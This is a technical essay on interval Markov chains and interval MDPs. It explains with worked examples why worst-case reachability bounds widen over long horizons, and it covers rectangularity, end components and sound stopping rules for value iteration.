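# Why reachability bounds from interval Markov decision processes widen over long horizons

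## Interval models and the worst-case recursion

A Markov chain models a system that moves at random between a finite number of states, one step at a time. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state. Snakes and ladders is an example, because the next square depends only on the present square and the die roll. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a controller that chooses one of several actions in each state, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing the action. A stationary policy uses only the present state, while a time-dependent policy may also use the number of steps left. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

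Many questions about such systems can be answered by computing a reachability probability, which is the probability that the system enters one of a chosen set of target states within a fixed number of steps T, called the horizon. The target states might be those in which a robot has hit a wall, or those in which it has found its charging station. If there is no limit on the number of steps, the problem is called unbounded reachability.

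An interval MDP gives each transition probability as a range, such as 0.1 to 0.3. Without actions, it is an interval Markov chain. In both models, the reachability probability is also a range, with a lower and an upper bound. As the horizon grows, these bounds often move apart, sometimes getting so close to 0 and 1 that they are uninformative. Some of this widening reflects real ignorance, since small uncertainties about single steps add up over many steps. The rest is an artefact, because separate ranges don't record how the unknown quantities depend on one another, and a calculation that ignores this dependence includes cases that cannot occur.

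### Where the intervals come from

The transition probabilities of real systems are rarely known. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) note that analysts usually either estimate them from a limited number of observations or replace the true dynamics with a simplified theoretical model.

If a log holds 100 departures from some state, 12 of them to state B, the estimated probability of moving to B is 0.12, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.20. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a policy's value depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, so a policy that does well under the estimates is not guaranteed to do well under other probabilities, even close ones. Instead of relying on the estimates alone,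 one can define a set of all the transition probabilities that the data leave plausible and compute the worst result over that set. The set could include, for instance, all probabilities within some margin of the estimates, with a narrower margin where the log has more data. If the set contains all the true probabilities at once with 95 per cent probability, the worst-case guarantee holds with at least that probability.

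Intervals also arise from approximation. A robot's position is continuous, so to build a finite model, an analyst divides the floor into cells and treats each cell as a state. The probability of moving from one cell to the next depends on where in the cell the robot stands, so the finite model can only assign it a range. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008), in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, mention a path-finding example of this sort, alongside an MDP for routing aircraft based on past weather data.

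An interval MDP assigns a lower and an upper probability to each combination of state, action and next state. A distribution over next states is feasible if every entry lies in its interval and the entries add up to 1. A feasible distribution exists only if the lower probabilities sum to at most 1 and the upper probabilities to at least 1.

### The recursion and its sorting rule

With exact transition probabilities, a backward calculation gives the bounded reachability probability. With no steps left, a state's value (its probability of reaching the target) is 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere. With *k* steps left, the value of a state outside the target is the average of its successors' values with *k* − 1 steps left, weighted by the transition probabilities.

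For intervals, the standard device is an adversary, an imagined opponent who picks a feasible distribution so as to make the result as bad, or as good, as possible. Robust value iteration runs the backward calculation twice, with this opponent at work in every state and at every step. Write L for the lower bound and U for the upper bound. Then L₀(s) = U₀(s) = 1 if s is in the target and 0 if not, and for every state s outside the target

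Lₖ(s) = min Σ p(s′) Lₖ₋₁(s′)

Uₖ(s) = max Σ p(s′) Uₖ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over the successors s′, and the minimum and maximum run over all feasible distributions p out of s. States in the target keep the value 1. After T rounds, L and U bound the probability of reaching the target within T steps.

In a model with actions, a controller who wants to reach the target takes, in each state, the action with the largest minimum probability of reaching it. Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024), in *IntervalMDP.jl*, call the resulting value the maximum pessimistic probability; replacing the inner minimum with a maximum gives the optimistic one. For a bounded horizon, the best policy may depend on the number of steps left, because an action that helps over fifty steps may be useless when only two remain.

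The main computation is the inner minimum and maximum. For example, a state might have three successors with values 1, 0.4 and 0 and probability intervals [0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.5]. Both calculations start by giving each successor its lower bound, which uses 0.6 of the probability and leaves 0.4 to distribute. For the maximum, the successor with value 1 receives 0.2, which brings it to its upper bound. The remaining 0.2 goes to the successor with value 0.4, and the successor with value 0 stays at its lower bound. For the minimum, the 0.4 goes to the successors in the opposite order.

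| Successor's value | Interval | Probability in the maximum | Probability in the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | [0.2, 0.6] | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | [0.3, 0.5] | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The rule is to sort the successors from highest to lowest value, set each probability to the lower end of its interval, and then distribute the remaining probability in that order, raising each successor to its upper end before moving to the next. This gives the maximum average. If a distribution left room at a higher-valued successor while a lower-valued one held more than its minimum, moving a little probability from the lower to the higher would raise the average. Apart from ties, only the distribution produced by the rule rules out such a move. The same argument with the order reversed gives the minimum.

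The recursion requires probabilities to add up to 1, which narrows the range to between 0.26 and 0.46. Without that constraint, choosing the end of each interval separately to maximise the result would give 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.54, using probabilities that sum to 1.2. Choosing the ends to minimise it would give 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.18, using probabilities that sum to 0.8.

Widths accumulate from round to round. Suppose that in the next round the middle successor's value is itself uncertain, with bounds of 0.3 and 0.5 from the previous round. The order of the successors does not change, so neither do the probabilities. The minimum becomes 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.22 and the maximum 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50. The width grows from 0.20 to 0.28, and the additional 0.08 is the successor's own width of 0.2 times the 0.4 probability of going there. Every round adds new uncertainty about the present step to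 a weighted share of the uncertainty about all later steps. Probability that enters the target, or a state from which the target cannot be reached, stops contributing to the width, which can limit the total.

### From discounted rewards to reachability

Grand-Clément dates robust MDPs back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Givan, Leach and Dean studied the interval version, which they called bounded-parameter MDPs, in a 2000 paper that is also a source of the sorting rule. In 2005, Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui generalized the worst-case recursion to other sets of plausible distributions, including ellipsoids and sets of all distributions within a given statistical distance of an estimate.

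The convergence proofs for bounded-parameter MDPs relied on discounting, which multiplies a reward *k* steps in the future by γᵏ, with γ below 1. Each round of the recursion then multiplies any remaining error by at most γ, whatever the starting values. A bounded horizon doesn't need discounting, since T rounds give the answer. Unbounded reachability is harder because a visit to the target counts in full however late it happens, so the errors need not shrink. For example, any value satisfies the equation for a state that returns to itself with certainty.

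Wu and Koutsoukos closed this gap by giving the target a single reward of 1 and sending the system from there to a terminal state with no reward, so that no loop can collect the reward twice. If all values start at 0, they rise steadily to the smallest solution of the equations, which is the reachability probability. Wu and Koutsoukos also showed that the number of rounds needed is polynomial in the number of states, actions and bits that describe the model.

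The recursion runs fast in software, largely because each state's inner problem can be solved independently. Mathiesen and colleagues wrote a Julia package that solves these problems in parallel and, on a graphics processor, also parallelises the sorting and pouring within each state. They compared it with the two other tools they knew of on 35 models, with a horizon of 200 steps. On the largest model, the older tools took 6,865 and 1,235 seconds, while the new package took 372 seconds on an ordinary processor and 30 on a graphics processor. By 2024, computing interval bounds for models with tens of millions of transitions therefore took minutes. Whether the bounds are narrow enough to be useful depends on the shape of the uncertainty.

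### Rectangular and coupled sets

The transition probabilities of a Markov chain form a table with one row per state, and each row gives the probabilities of the next states. An uncertainty set contains every table that the analyst considers possible. The set is rectangular if the choice of one row never restricts the choice of another, so any admissible row for state 1 can be combined with any admissible row for state 2. Equivalently, the set is a Cartesian product of one set of rows per state.

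An MDP has a row of transition probabilities for each action in each state, so rectangularity has two definitions. A set is rectangular by state and action (sa-rectangular) if all the rows can vary independently. It is rectangular by state (s-rectangular) if rows for different states can vary independently, while rows for different actions in the same state may be linked. For example, suppose one action reaches the target with probability *w* and another with probability 1 − *w*, where *w* is between 0.3 and 0.7. A controller who tosses a fair coin between them reaches the target with probability 0.5, whatever *w* is. An adversary who can set the two rows separately can make both probabilities 0.3, which lowers the controller's guarantee to 0.3. A stationary policy that never randomises avoids this particular loss because it uses only one action per state. Interval MDPs are sa-rectangular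 because no interval depends on another.

A set is coupled, meaning not rectangular, when choices at different states restrict each other, most often because several rows depend on the same unknown parameter. Its rectangular extension is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The extension consists of every table formed by choosing, independently for each state, a row that occurs at that state in some admissible table.

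A two-state example shows what the rectangular extension adds. From state A the system hits the target with probability *x* and otherwise moves to B. From B it hits the target with probability *y* and otherwise moves back to A. If a single unknown quantity governs both, so that *y* = 1 − *x*, and *x* lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the possible pairs (*x*, *y*) form the falling diagonal of a square. The rectangular extension is the whole square. It adds pairs that no value of the parameter produces, including the corner (0.1, 0.1), where the target is hard to hit from either state, and the corner (0.9, 0.9), where it is easy to hit from both.

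When the system starts in A and has two steps, it misses the target only if it misses from A and then from B. On the diagonal, the reachability probability is therefore 1 − (1 − *x*)*x*, which lies between 0.75 and 0.91. On the square, it can be as low as 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 and as high as 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. The extension contains the diagonal, so its bounds are valid but much too wide.

### Why the recursion needs rectangularity

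Robust value iteration solves a separate minimisation for each state and combines the results as if they came from one system. In the two-state example, the minimisation at A sets *x* to 0.1 and the one at B sets *y* to 0.1. If the set is rectangular, both choices can hold in the same transition table, so the combined answer is a real worst case. If the set is coupled, the choices may conflict, as they do when *y* = 0.1 means *x* = 0.9. The recursion still returns the value for the rectangular extension, because it uses only the list of possible rows for each state.

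Grand-Clément gives an exact form of this requirement. For a closed and bounded uncertainty set, the recursion yields the correct worst-case optimum for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor if and only if the convex hull of the set (the set together with all mixtures of its members) is rectangular by state. The proof uses a condition called simultaneous solvability, which requires that, for any weights on the successors, a single table minimises the weighted sums of all the states at once. The theorem refers to the convex hull because the minimum of a weighted sum always occurs at a corner of the set, so adding or removing interior points does not change the minimum.

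The theorem concerns discounted returns rather than reachability, although the two-state example shows the same kind of conflict. It also covers all rewards together. For one particular target, a coupled set may lose nothing to its extension, because the same parameter value may be worst in every state. The loss arises when the worst value differs between states. Even then, one cannot simply drop the recursion, because computing exact worst cases over coupled sets is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all of them is unlikely to exist.

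### Three links that an interval model can drop

Between an unknown system and its interval bounds, then, lie several separate enlargements, and each of them cuts a different link.

An interval model can lose links between the probabilities of a state's successors. In the worked example, the three successors have values 1, 0.4 and 0. Suppose that one unknown quantity *z* between 0 and 1 determines all three probabilities, with 0.1 + 0.2*z* for the best successor, 0.6 − 0.4*z* for the middle one and 0.3 + 0.2*z* for the worst. For example, *z* could represent turbulence, which moves probability from the middle outcome to both extremes. As *z* varies, each probability covers exactly its interval from the worked example. But the average is now 0.34 + 0.04*z*, so it ranges from 0.34 to 0.38, whereas the intervals gave 0.26 to 0.46. Four fifths of that width came from combinations in which the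 best outcome becomes more likely and the worst does not, or the reverse.

Restoring this link takes comparatively little computation. It involves only one state, so a set that preserves it can still be rectangular, and the recursion stays exact with a different inner step in place of the sorting rule. Ho and colleagues study sets of this type. Instead of a separate interval for each probability, they put one budget on the total deviation of a state's probabilities from their estimates, so a large error in one probability leaves less room for errors in the others. For the families of sets they treat, their algorithms are often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP.

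The falling diagonal represented links between states. A shared parameter, such as the wind over a region or the wear of a part that matters in many states, makes rows of the transition matrix depend on each other, and the rectangular extension removes that dependence. The theorem rules out an easy fix here, because keeping the dependence means giving up rectangularity.

The remaining dependence is between time steps. A fixed adversary picks all the transition probabilities once, before the run starts, while a time-varying adversary may pick new ones at every step after seeing the current state. Wu and Koutsoukos define an interval model as a set of ordinary MDPs, each with constant probabilities, and contrast it with models in which an adversary picks a new distribution at every step. Robust value iteration, however, performs a new minimisation in each round. If the order of the successors'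 values changes between rounds, the distribution chosen for the same state changes too. For rectangular sets and discounted returns over an infinite horizon, the two adversaries do equally well against a stationary policy, but over a finite horizon the time-varying one can do better.

The two-state example shows that holding the parameter constant over time can matter even when the link between states is intact. Suppose *y* = 1 − *x* at every step, but the adversary can change *x* over time. At A, the adversary sets *x* to 0.1. If the system survives, it moves to B, where the adversary sets *x* to 0.9, so *y* is 0.1. The probability of reaching the target in two steps is 0.19, the same as on the full square. Getting the true lower bound of 0.75 requires holding the parameter equal across states and constant over time, and dropping either requirement lowers the bound to 0.19. Grand-Clément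 has a similar example with discounted rewards, in which an adversary who alternates between two tables keeps the return at zero, while any constant choice leaves it positive.

Whether a bound is too wide depends on the question. A bound of 0.19 to 0.99 shows that the probability exceeds 0.1 but not whether it exceeds 0.9. A safety engineer who has to show that a crash is unlikely needs only the upper bound, and 0.99 is too high to help. A bound is called vacuous when it is so close to [0, 1] that it answers no question anyone would ask. In the two-state example, this happens when *x* may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The interval recursion then returns exactly [0, 1] at every horizon, because the lower ends of zero let the adversary avoid the target forever. If both states share one constant *x*, however, the probability of reaching the target within ten steps is above 0.999 for every *x*.

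## A machine that may fail at every step

The simplest model with widening bounds has two states, working and failed. At every step a working machine fails with some probability *p*. The engineer knows only that *p* lies between *l* and *u*. A failed machine stays failed. The failed state is the target, so the reachability probability is the chance that the machine fails within T steps.

Robust value iteration reduces to one line here. With *k* steps left, the lower bound for a working machine is the smallest value of *p* + (1 − *p*)Lₖ₋₁ for *p* in [*l*, *u*]. Failing contributes 1 and surviving contributes Lₖ₋₁, which never exceeds 1, so the adversary who wants few failures always takes *p* = *l*. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives 1 − Lₖ = (1 − *l*)(1 − Lₖ₋₁), and since L₀ = 0, T rounds multiply T such factors together. The upper bound works the same way with *u*:

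lower bound = 1 − (1 − *l*)ᵀ

upper bound = 1 − (1 − *u*)ᵀ

### Where the gap peaks

The gap between the bounds is (1 − *l*)ᵀ − (1 − *u*)ᵀ, the difference between two survival probabilities. At one step it equals *u* − *l*, and at first it grows by almost that amount with every further step. Later both survival probabilities approach 0 and the gap closes again, provided *l* is positive. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the horizon at which the gap is widest:

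T* = ln[ln(1 − *u*) / ln(1 − *l*)] / ln[(1 − *l*) / (1 − *u*)]

For *l* = 0.001 and *u* = 0.002 this comes to about 693 steps.

| Horizon T | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.181 | 0.086 |
| 693 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 2,300 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.090 |
| 5,000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.007 |

An uncertainty of 0.001 in the failure probability of a single step has become an uncertainty of 0.25 over the whole run. The largest gap between the bounds depends almost entirely on the ratio *r* = *u*/*l*. For small probabilities it is close to *r*^(−1/(*r*−1)) × (1 − 1/*r*), which gives 0.035 for a ratio of 1.1, 0.25 for a ratio of 2 and 0.70 for a ratio of 10. The interval from 0.00001 to 0.0001 is only 0.00009 wide, but its ratio is 10, so the bounds are 0.70 apart after about 25,600 steps.

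If *l* is 0, the ratio is infinite and the gap never closes, because the lower bound stays at 0 for every horizon. With *u* still at 0.002, the upper bound is the same as before and passes 0.99 near step 2,300, so the interval then covers almost all of [0, 1].

### The same bounds for a constant *p*

The recursion lets the adversary change *p* at every step, but this freedom does not cause the widening. If *p* is fixed for the whole run, the machine fails within T steps with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ. This rises with *p*, so its minimum, at *p* = *l*, and its maximum, at *p* = *u*, are exactly the bounds above. Every value between them is attained by some *p* in the interval. If the adversary varies *p*, the probability is one minus a product of T factors, each between 1 − *u* and 1 − *l*, so it stays in the same range.

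The worst value of *p* is the same at every step, unlike in a random walk with an unknown bias, so requiring *p* to stay constant across steps cannot narrow the range. The gap of 0.25 at step 693 therefore reflects real uncertainty about *p*, because two machines that both fit the engineer's knowledge fail by then with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.75.

### What does narrow the range

More data lowers the upper bound, but long horizons require a lot of it. Suppose a log of *n* steps contains no failure. The usual 95 per cent upper limit on the failure probability per step is the *u* for which such a log would have a probability of 0.05, that is, (1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05. About 1,500 failure-free steps give *u* = 0.002. Putting *u* into the formula for the upper bound gives 1 − 0.05^(T/*n*), which depends only on the ratio of the horizon T to the log length *n*. The bound is 0.95 if the log is as long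 as the horizon and 0.26 if it is ten times as long. Lowering the bound to 0.05 takes a log about 58 times as long as the horizon.

Once failures occur, the ratio *u*/*l* depends on how many there are. About 35 failures in 24,000 steps give an interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.002. Reducing the ratio to 1.1, which reduces the peak gap to 0.035, takes around 1,700 failures.

If the lower bound *l* on *p* is positive, the gap eventually closes, but only over a horizon several times 1/*l*. With *l* at one in a million and *u* at 0.002, the gap still climbs to about 0.996 near step 3,800, and the lower bound on the probability of failure does not reach one half until about step 693,000. A positive *l* also does not help an engineer show that failure is unlikely, because it leaves the upper bound on that probability unchanged.

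A safe state that the machine never leaves helps that engineer more. If the machine finishes its job and shuts down with probability *c* at each step, fails with probability *p*, and otherwise carries on, the probability that it ever fails is *p*/(*p* + *c*). With *c* = 0.01 and *p* at most 0.002, this is at most 0.167, however long the horizon. For *p* between 0.001 and 0.002, the bounds settle at 0.091 and 0.167, so they no longer meet, but they also never become vacuous. The cap requires a positive lower limit for *c*, because if the interval for *c* starts at 0, the adversary can keep the machine running and the upper bound climbs to 1 as before.

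### A goal the system may never reach

Now suppose the target is desirable. A robot tries to dock at its charging station and succeeds at each attempt with a probability somewhere in [0, *g*]. If it fails, its state is unchanged and it tries again. The bounds are calculated as for the machine with *l* = 0, so with *g* = 0.3 they are 0 and 0.97 after ten attempts. Here the lower bound matters, because the controller has to guarantee success. That bound is 0 at every horizon, since the adversary can pick 0 at each attempt and the robot then never docks.

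If the probability of success at each attempt has a positive lower limit, even a small one, the lower bound on reachability approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. With a limit of 0.01, the bound passes 0.99 after 459 attempts. A modest amount of data can establish such a limit, since five successes in a hundred attempts give a 95 per cent lower confidence limit of about 0.016.

*Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Sangalli, Reubsaet and colleagues, 2025) gives a test that finds the states with a lower bound of 0 before computing any probabilities. It applies to chains in which each state has a set of possible rows, including interval chains. The test starts with the target set and adds every state whose smallest probability of moving into the set in one step is positive, repeating until no more states can be added. The states left outside are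 exactly those whose lower probability of ever reaching the target is 0, because a single admissible table prevents all of them from reaching it. In the docking example the test ends at once, since the smallest probability of moving into the target is 0. In a larger model, one such state can reduce the lower bound to 0 for every state whose routes to the target all pass through it.

### Open and closed intervals

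An engineer may object that the docking probability is surely not zero, only unknown and perhaps small. The open interval (0, 1) expresses this by excluding the endpoints that the closed interval [0, 1] includes. *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains* (Sproston, 2018) examines a state that moves to the target with a probability in (0, 1) and otherwise stays put. If the probability has a constant value λ, the system reaches the target within *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ, which tends to 1 as *k* grows for every λ above 0. Every chain in the open model therefore eventually reaches the target with probability 1. Closing the interval admits λ = 0, and the minimum probability of reaching the target drops from 1 to 0.

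Repeated attempts may never succeed if the adversary can change the probability over time. In Sproston's example, the probability of success is 1/2 at the first attempt and halves at each later one. It is never 0, yet the system reaches the target with a total probability of only about 0.71. Starting the sequence lower can make this total arbitrarily small. The adversary needs unlimited memory to do this, as Sproston notes in the journal version of *Qualitative reachability for open interval Markov chains*. With finite memory, it can use only finitely many values, the smallest of which is positive, so repeated attempts eventually succeed.

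An open interval does not tighten reachability bounds over a bounded horizon, even if the probability is constant. If λ is one in a million, the probability of at least one success in a thousand attempts is about 0.001, and smaller values of λ bring it arbitrarily close to 0. An open interval therefore helps only in determining whether a system with a constant, unknown chance of success ever succeeds.

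### End components

A zero in the interval also upsets the equations behind the recursion. Over an unlimited horizon, the docking robot's lower bound *x* must satisfy

*x* = min over *p* in [0, *g*] of *p* + (1 − *p*)*x*

When *x* is at most 1, the right-hand side reaches its minimum, *x*, at *p* = 0, so every number from 0 to 1 is a solution. If *p* has a positive lower bound *l*, the equation becomes *x* = *l* + (1 − *l*)*x*, and its only solution is *x* = 1.

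The cause is an end component, a set of states in which the system can stay forever. For interval chains, *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of states for which at least one admissible transition table lets the system get from any state in the set to any other but never leave. If *p* = 0 is allowed, the robot's searching state is an end component on its own. An interval model can even have end components that no real system has, such as A and B in the earlier two-state example when *x* may lie anywhere in [0, 1].

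Upper bounds can be too high when leaving an end component does not guarantee success. Suppose an idle machine starts a trial run with a probability anywhere in [0, 1], and a trial succeeds half the time and otherwise wrecks the machine. The highest possible chance of success is 0.5, but the equation for the idle state is *x* = max(*x*, 0.5), which holds for every *x* from 0.5 to 1. Sangalli and colleagues construct a three-state example with the same range of false solutions, in which no single table attains the true value of 0.5. They prove that fixing the cut-off states at 0 gives the equations for the lower probability a unique solution. For the upper probability they need a further condition, which holds if every admissible table cuts off the same states.

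The general fix is to remove the end components before solving. *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) uses one reduction for minimum probabilities and another for maximum ones. For the minimum, an adversary who can keep the system in an end component will do so, so the reduction merges all end components except the target into one dead state with value 0. For the maximum, staying in an end component gains nothing, so the reduction replaces each one with a single state that keeps only the actions leading out. An end component with no way out joins the dead state. The idle machine can then no longer stay idle, so *x* = 0.5 is the only solution.

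Heck and colleagues do both jobs with one transformation for interval chains. They collapse each end component into a single state, give every transition out of it the interval [0, 1], and add a transition to the dead state, also with [0, 1], to represent never leaving. The equations then have one solution, and the lower and upper probabilities of ever reaching the target stay the same. The transformation doesn't preserve the probabilities for a bounded horizon, because the docking robot's interval [0, *g*] becomes [0, 1], so the robot could now succeed at the first attempt with probability as high as 1.

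### Stopping soundly

An unlimited horizon has no last round, so the program needs a rule for stopping. A common rule is to stop when a round changes no value by more than some tolerance, and *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) gives 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶ as frequent choices. For the failing machine with *p* = 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.001, the program stops after the first round, which raises the value from 0 to 0.001. It reports 0.001, although the true probability of ever failing is 1.

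Haddad and Monmege demonstrated the fault in PRISM, a widely used program for analysing such models. Their chain has 21 states in a row. The system starts in the middle and steps to either side with equal probability. From then on, each step takes it one state further out or back to the middle, again with equal probability, until it reaches one of the two ends. By symmetry, it reaches the left end with probability 0.5. With a tolerance of 10⁻³, PRISM stopped after 10 iterations and returned 0.000977. With its alternative stopping rule, which uses relative changes, it stopped after 780 iterations and returned 0.198. Both times it reported convergence without warning.

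A sound stopping rule needs a second sequence that approaches the answer from the other side. The ordinary iteration starts from 0 outside the target and rises, while the second starts from 1 everywhere except in the dead state and falls. The true value always lies between them, so the program can stop when they differ by less than the tolerance. Haddad and Monmege call this interval iteration, a confusing name here because its intervals enclose a numerical answer, not uncertain transition probabilities. An interval model needs it twice, once for the lower bound and once for the upper. On the 21-state chain, interval iteration took 10,548 steps and enclosed the answer between 0.4995 and 0.5005. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), two groups found this rule independently, and until about a decade earlier the standard iteration in popular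 tools had no sound stopping rule.

Removing end components makes the two sequences meet. Otherwise, for the idle machine, the falling sequence would stay at its starting value of 1, while the rising one stops at 0.5. The removal also lets Haddad and Monmege limit the number of steps. Let η be the smallest positive transition probability, and let I be the number of steps within which the system can reach the target or the dead state under any policy. Every I steps then multiply the gap by at most 1 − η^I, so a tolerance ε takes at most I × ⌈log ε / log(1 − η^I)⌉ steps. For the 21-state chain, with η = 0.5 and I = 10, the limit is about 70,700 steps, nearly seven times what the program needed. For the machine with *p* = 0.001, it is 6,905 steps, and the iteration uses all of them. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval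 Iteration for MDPs* (2025) points out that rounding can prevent the two sequences from converging to a single value.

Sangalli and colleagues avoid the slow approach. They pick one transition table, solve its linear equations exactly, replace each row with the worst one for the resulting values, and repeat. In their experiments this took far fewer rounds than the theoretical worst case. For the lower bound, the first table must already cut off from the goal every state that some table can cut off. Otherwise, the docking robot's lower bound can come out as 1 instead of 0. Starting from *p* = 0.1 gives a success probability of 1, so both outcomes are worth 1, every *p* gives the same value, and the method can stop there.

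Lower bounds of zero cause a further difficulty when the model includes a controller. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2025) extends the two-sided rule to robust MDPs, assuming that the possible successors of each action are certain and only their probabilities are unknown. This allows the interval [0.001, 0.002] but not [0, 0.002]. Under the assumption, only the controller can decide to stay in an end component, so collapsing it loses nothing. If the adversary can remove successors, it can lock the controller into one part of an end component, so states that collapsing would merge may have different values. Without the assumption, Meggendorfer and colleagues still have an efficient sound method for maximising total reward, which includes reachability. For minimising it, they may have to list every possible set of successors, whose number can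 grow exponentially. They also report that both PRISM and the Julia package of Mathiesen and colleagues use unsound stopping rules for interval models. This does not affect the speed comparison described earlier, because its horizon was 200 steps.

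## A chain with a quick and a slow route to failure

In the failing machine, the same value of *p* was worst at every step, so an adversary gained nothing by being able to change it. In a slightly larger chain, the worst choice depends on how much time is left. From state s, the system fails with probability exactly 0.1, moves to state A with probability *q*, and otherwise stays in s. The engineer knows only that *q* lies between 0 and 0.9. From A, the system fails at the next step with probability 0.5 and otherwise becomes permanently safe. Moving to A is the quick route to failure, and staying in s, with a small chance of failure at every step, is the slow route.

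### Six steps

Failure is again the target, and the horizon is six steps. A has the value 0.5 as long as at least one step remains. For s, the upper bound is

Uₖ(s) = max over *q* of 0.1 + *q* Uₖ₋₁(A) + (0.9 − *q*) Uₖ₋₁(s)

By the sorting rule, the adversary puts the free probability of 0.9 on whichever of A and s has the higher value with one fewer step remaining.

| Steps left | Value of A after this step | Value of s after this step | Best *q* | Upper bound for s |
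|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | any | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.9 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.550 | 0 | 0.595 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.595 | 0 | 0.636 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.636 | 0 | 0.672 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.672 | 0 | 0.705 |

The adversary waits in s for four steps and then sends everything to A. The system fails during those four steps with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344. Otherwise, with probability 0.656, it is still in s with two steps left, and from there it fails with probability 0.55. Adding up the routes gives the same figure, 0.344 + 0.656 × 0.55 = 0.705.

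A fixed adversary has to choose one *q* for all six steps. Write *r* = 0.9 − *q* for the probability of staying in s. The system is still in s after *i* steps with probability *rⁱ*, so it fails directly from s with probability 0.1(1 + *r* + … + *r*⁵). Failing through A takes two steps, so the system must leave s by the fifth step, and the probability of this route is 0.5*q*(1 + *r* + … + *r*⁴). Always waiting (*q* = 0) gives a total failure probability of 0.469, and always moving (*q* = 0.9) gives 0.55. The best constant is about 0.35, which gives 0.216 + 0.369 = 0.585. It is a compromise, because the adversary cannot change *q* as the steps run out. With a larger *q* the system tends to leave the slow route too early, and with a smaller one it is often still in s at the end.

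The lower bound is 0.469 for both types of adversary, because failure within six steps is least likely when the adversary waits every time, and a constant *q* = 0 does the same. The recursion returns 0.469 to 0.705, while a constant *q* allows only 0.469 to 0.585. If *q* is a fixed property of the system, about half the width of the recursion's interval is an artefact of letting *q* change between steps.

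| Horizon T | Time-varying adversary | Best constant *q* | Failure probability with that *q* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.90 | 0.550 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.595 | 0.84 | 0.552 | 0.043 |
| 6 | 0.705 | 0.35 | 0.585 | 0.119 |
| 9 | 0.785 | 0.12 | 0.641 | 0.143 |
| 20 | 0.932 | 0 | 0.878 | 0.054 |
| 50 | 0.997 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.002 |

The gap is largest at nine steps. Beyond about a dozen steps, the best constant is 0, and the time-varying adversary's only remaining advantage is the switch to A at the end. That switch matters only if the system has survived until then, so the gap shrinks by a tenth with each additional step.

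### No time limit

Without a time limit, there is no last moment at which to switch. Always waiting leads to failure with probability 1, and always moving to A leads to failure with probability 0.55. Both strategies keep *q* constant, and varying *q* over time cannot produce a failure probability outside this range.

This holds for a large class of models. Krak, T'Joens and De Bock (2019), in *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, compared three ways of reading a set of transition tables. In the narrowest, one table from the set applies at every step. In a wider one, each step may use any table in the set, and the choice may depend on the whole history. The third uses Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's game-theoretic probability, in which the upper probability of an event is the smallest starting capital that guarantees a gambler, using only the bets on offer at each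 step, at least 1 at the end if the event occurs. For failure within six steps in the chain above, that capital is 0.705.

Krak and colleagues prove that the lower and upper probabilities of ever reaching the target, and the smallest and largest expected times to reach it, are the same in all three readings. Their result requires the set of tables to be closed, meaning it contains its limits, and convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Its rows must also be specified separately, which is their term for rectangularity. Interval chains with closed intervals meet all these conditions.

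The proof for the lower probability starts from the lower bounds for 1, 2, 3, … steps, which rise towards a limit that satisfies the equations of the recursion. Because the set is closed, each state has a row that attains the minimum in these equations, and because the rows are separate, these minimizing rows together form a single admissible table. The limit then also solves the ordinary equations for the Markov chain with that table. The chain's true probability of reaching the target is the smallest non-negative solution of those equations, so it is at most the limit. It is also at least the limit, since the time-varying adversary can use this table at every step, and the two are therefore equal.

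With a time limit, the argument fails at the choice of rows, because the best row may change from round to round, as it does for s between two and three steps from the end. Krak and colleagues note that the readings can already disagree about the state of the system two steps ahead.

The upper probability needs a longer proof, because a row may attain the maximum in the equations without making any progress. In the earlier example, staying idle satisfies the equation with 0.5 on both sides, yet a machine that stays idle never succeeds. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Weininger, Meggendorfer and Křetínský, 2022) sets out a shorter argument for interval chains. The feasible distributions out of a state form a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners, and every other distribution is a mixture of the corners. An adversary can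 therefore treat each corner as an action. In state s, the two actions are waiting and moving to A. This turns the interval chain into an ordinary MDP with finitely many actions, controlled by the adversary. In such an MDP, some policy that uses only the present state is optimal for reaching a target, and such a policy is a fixed table.

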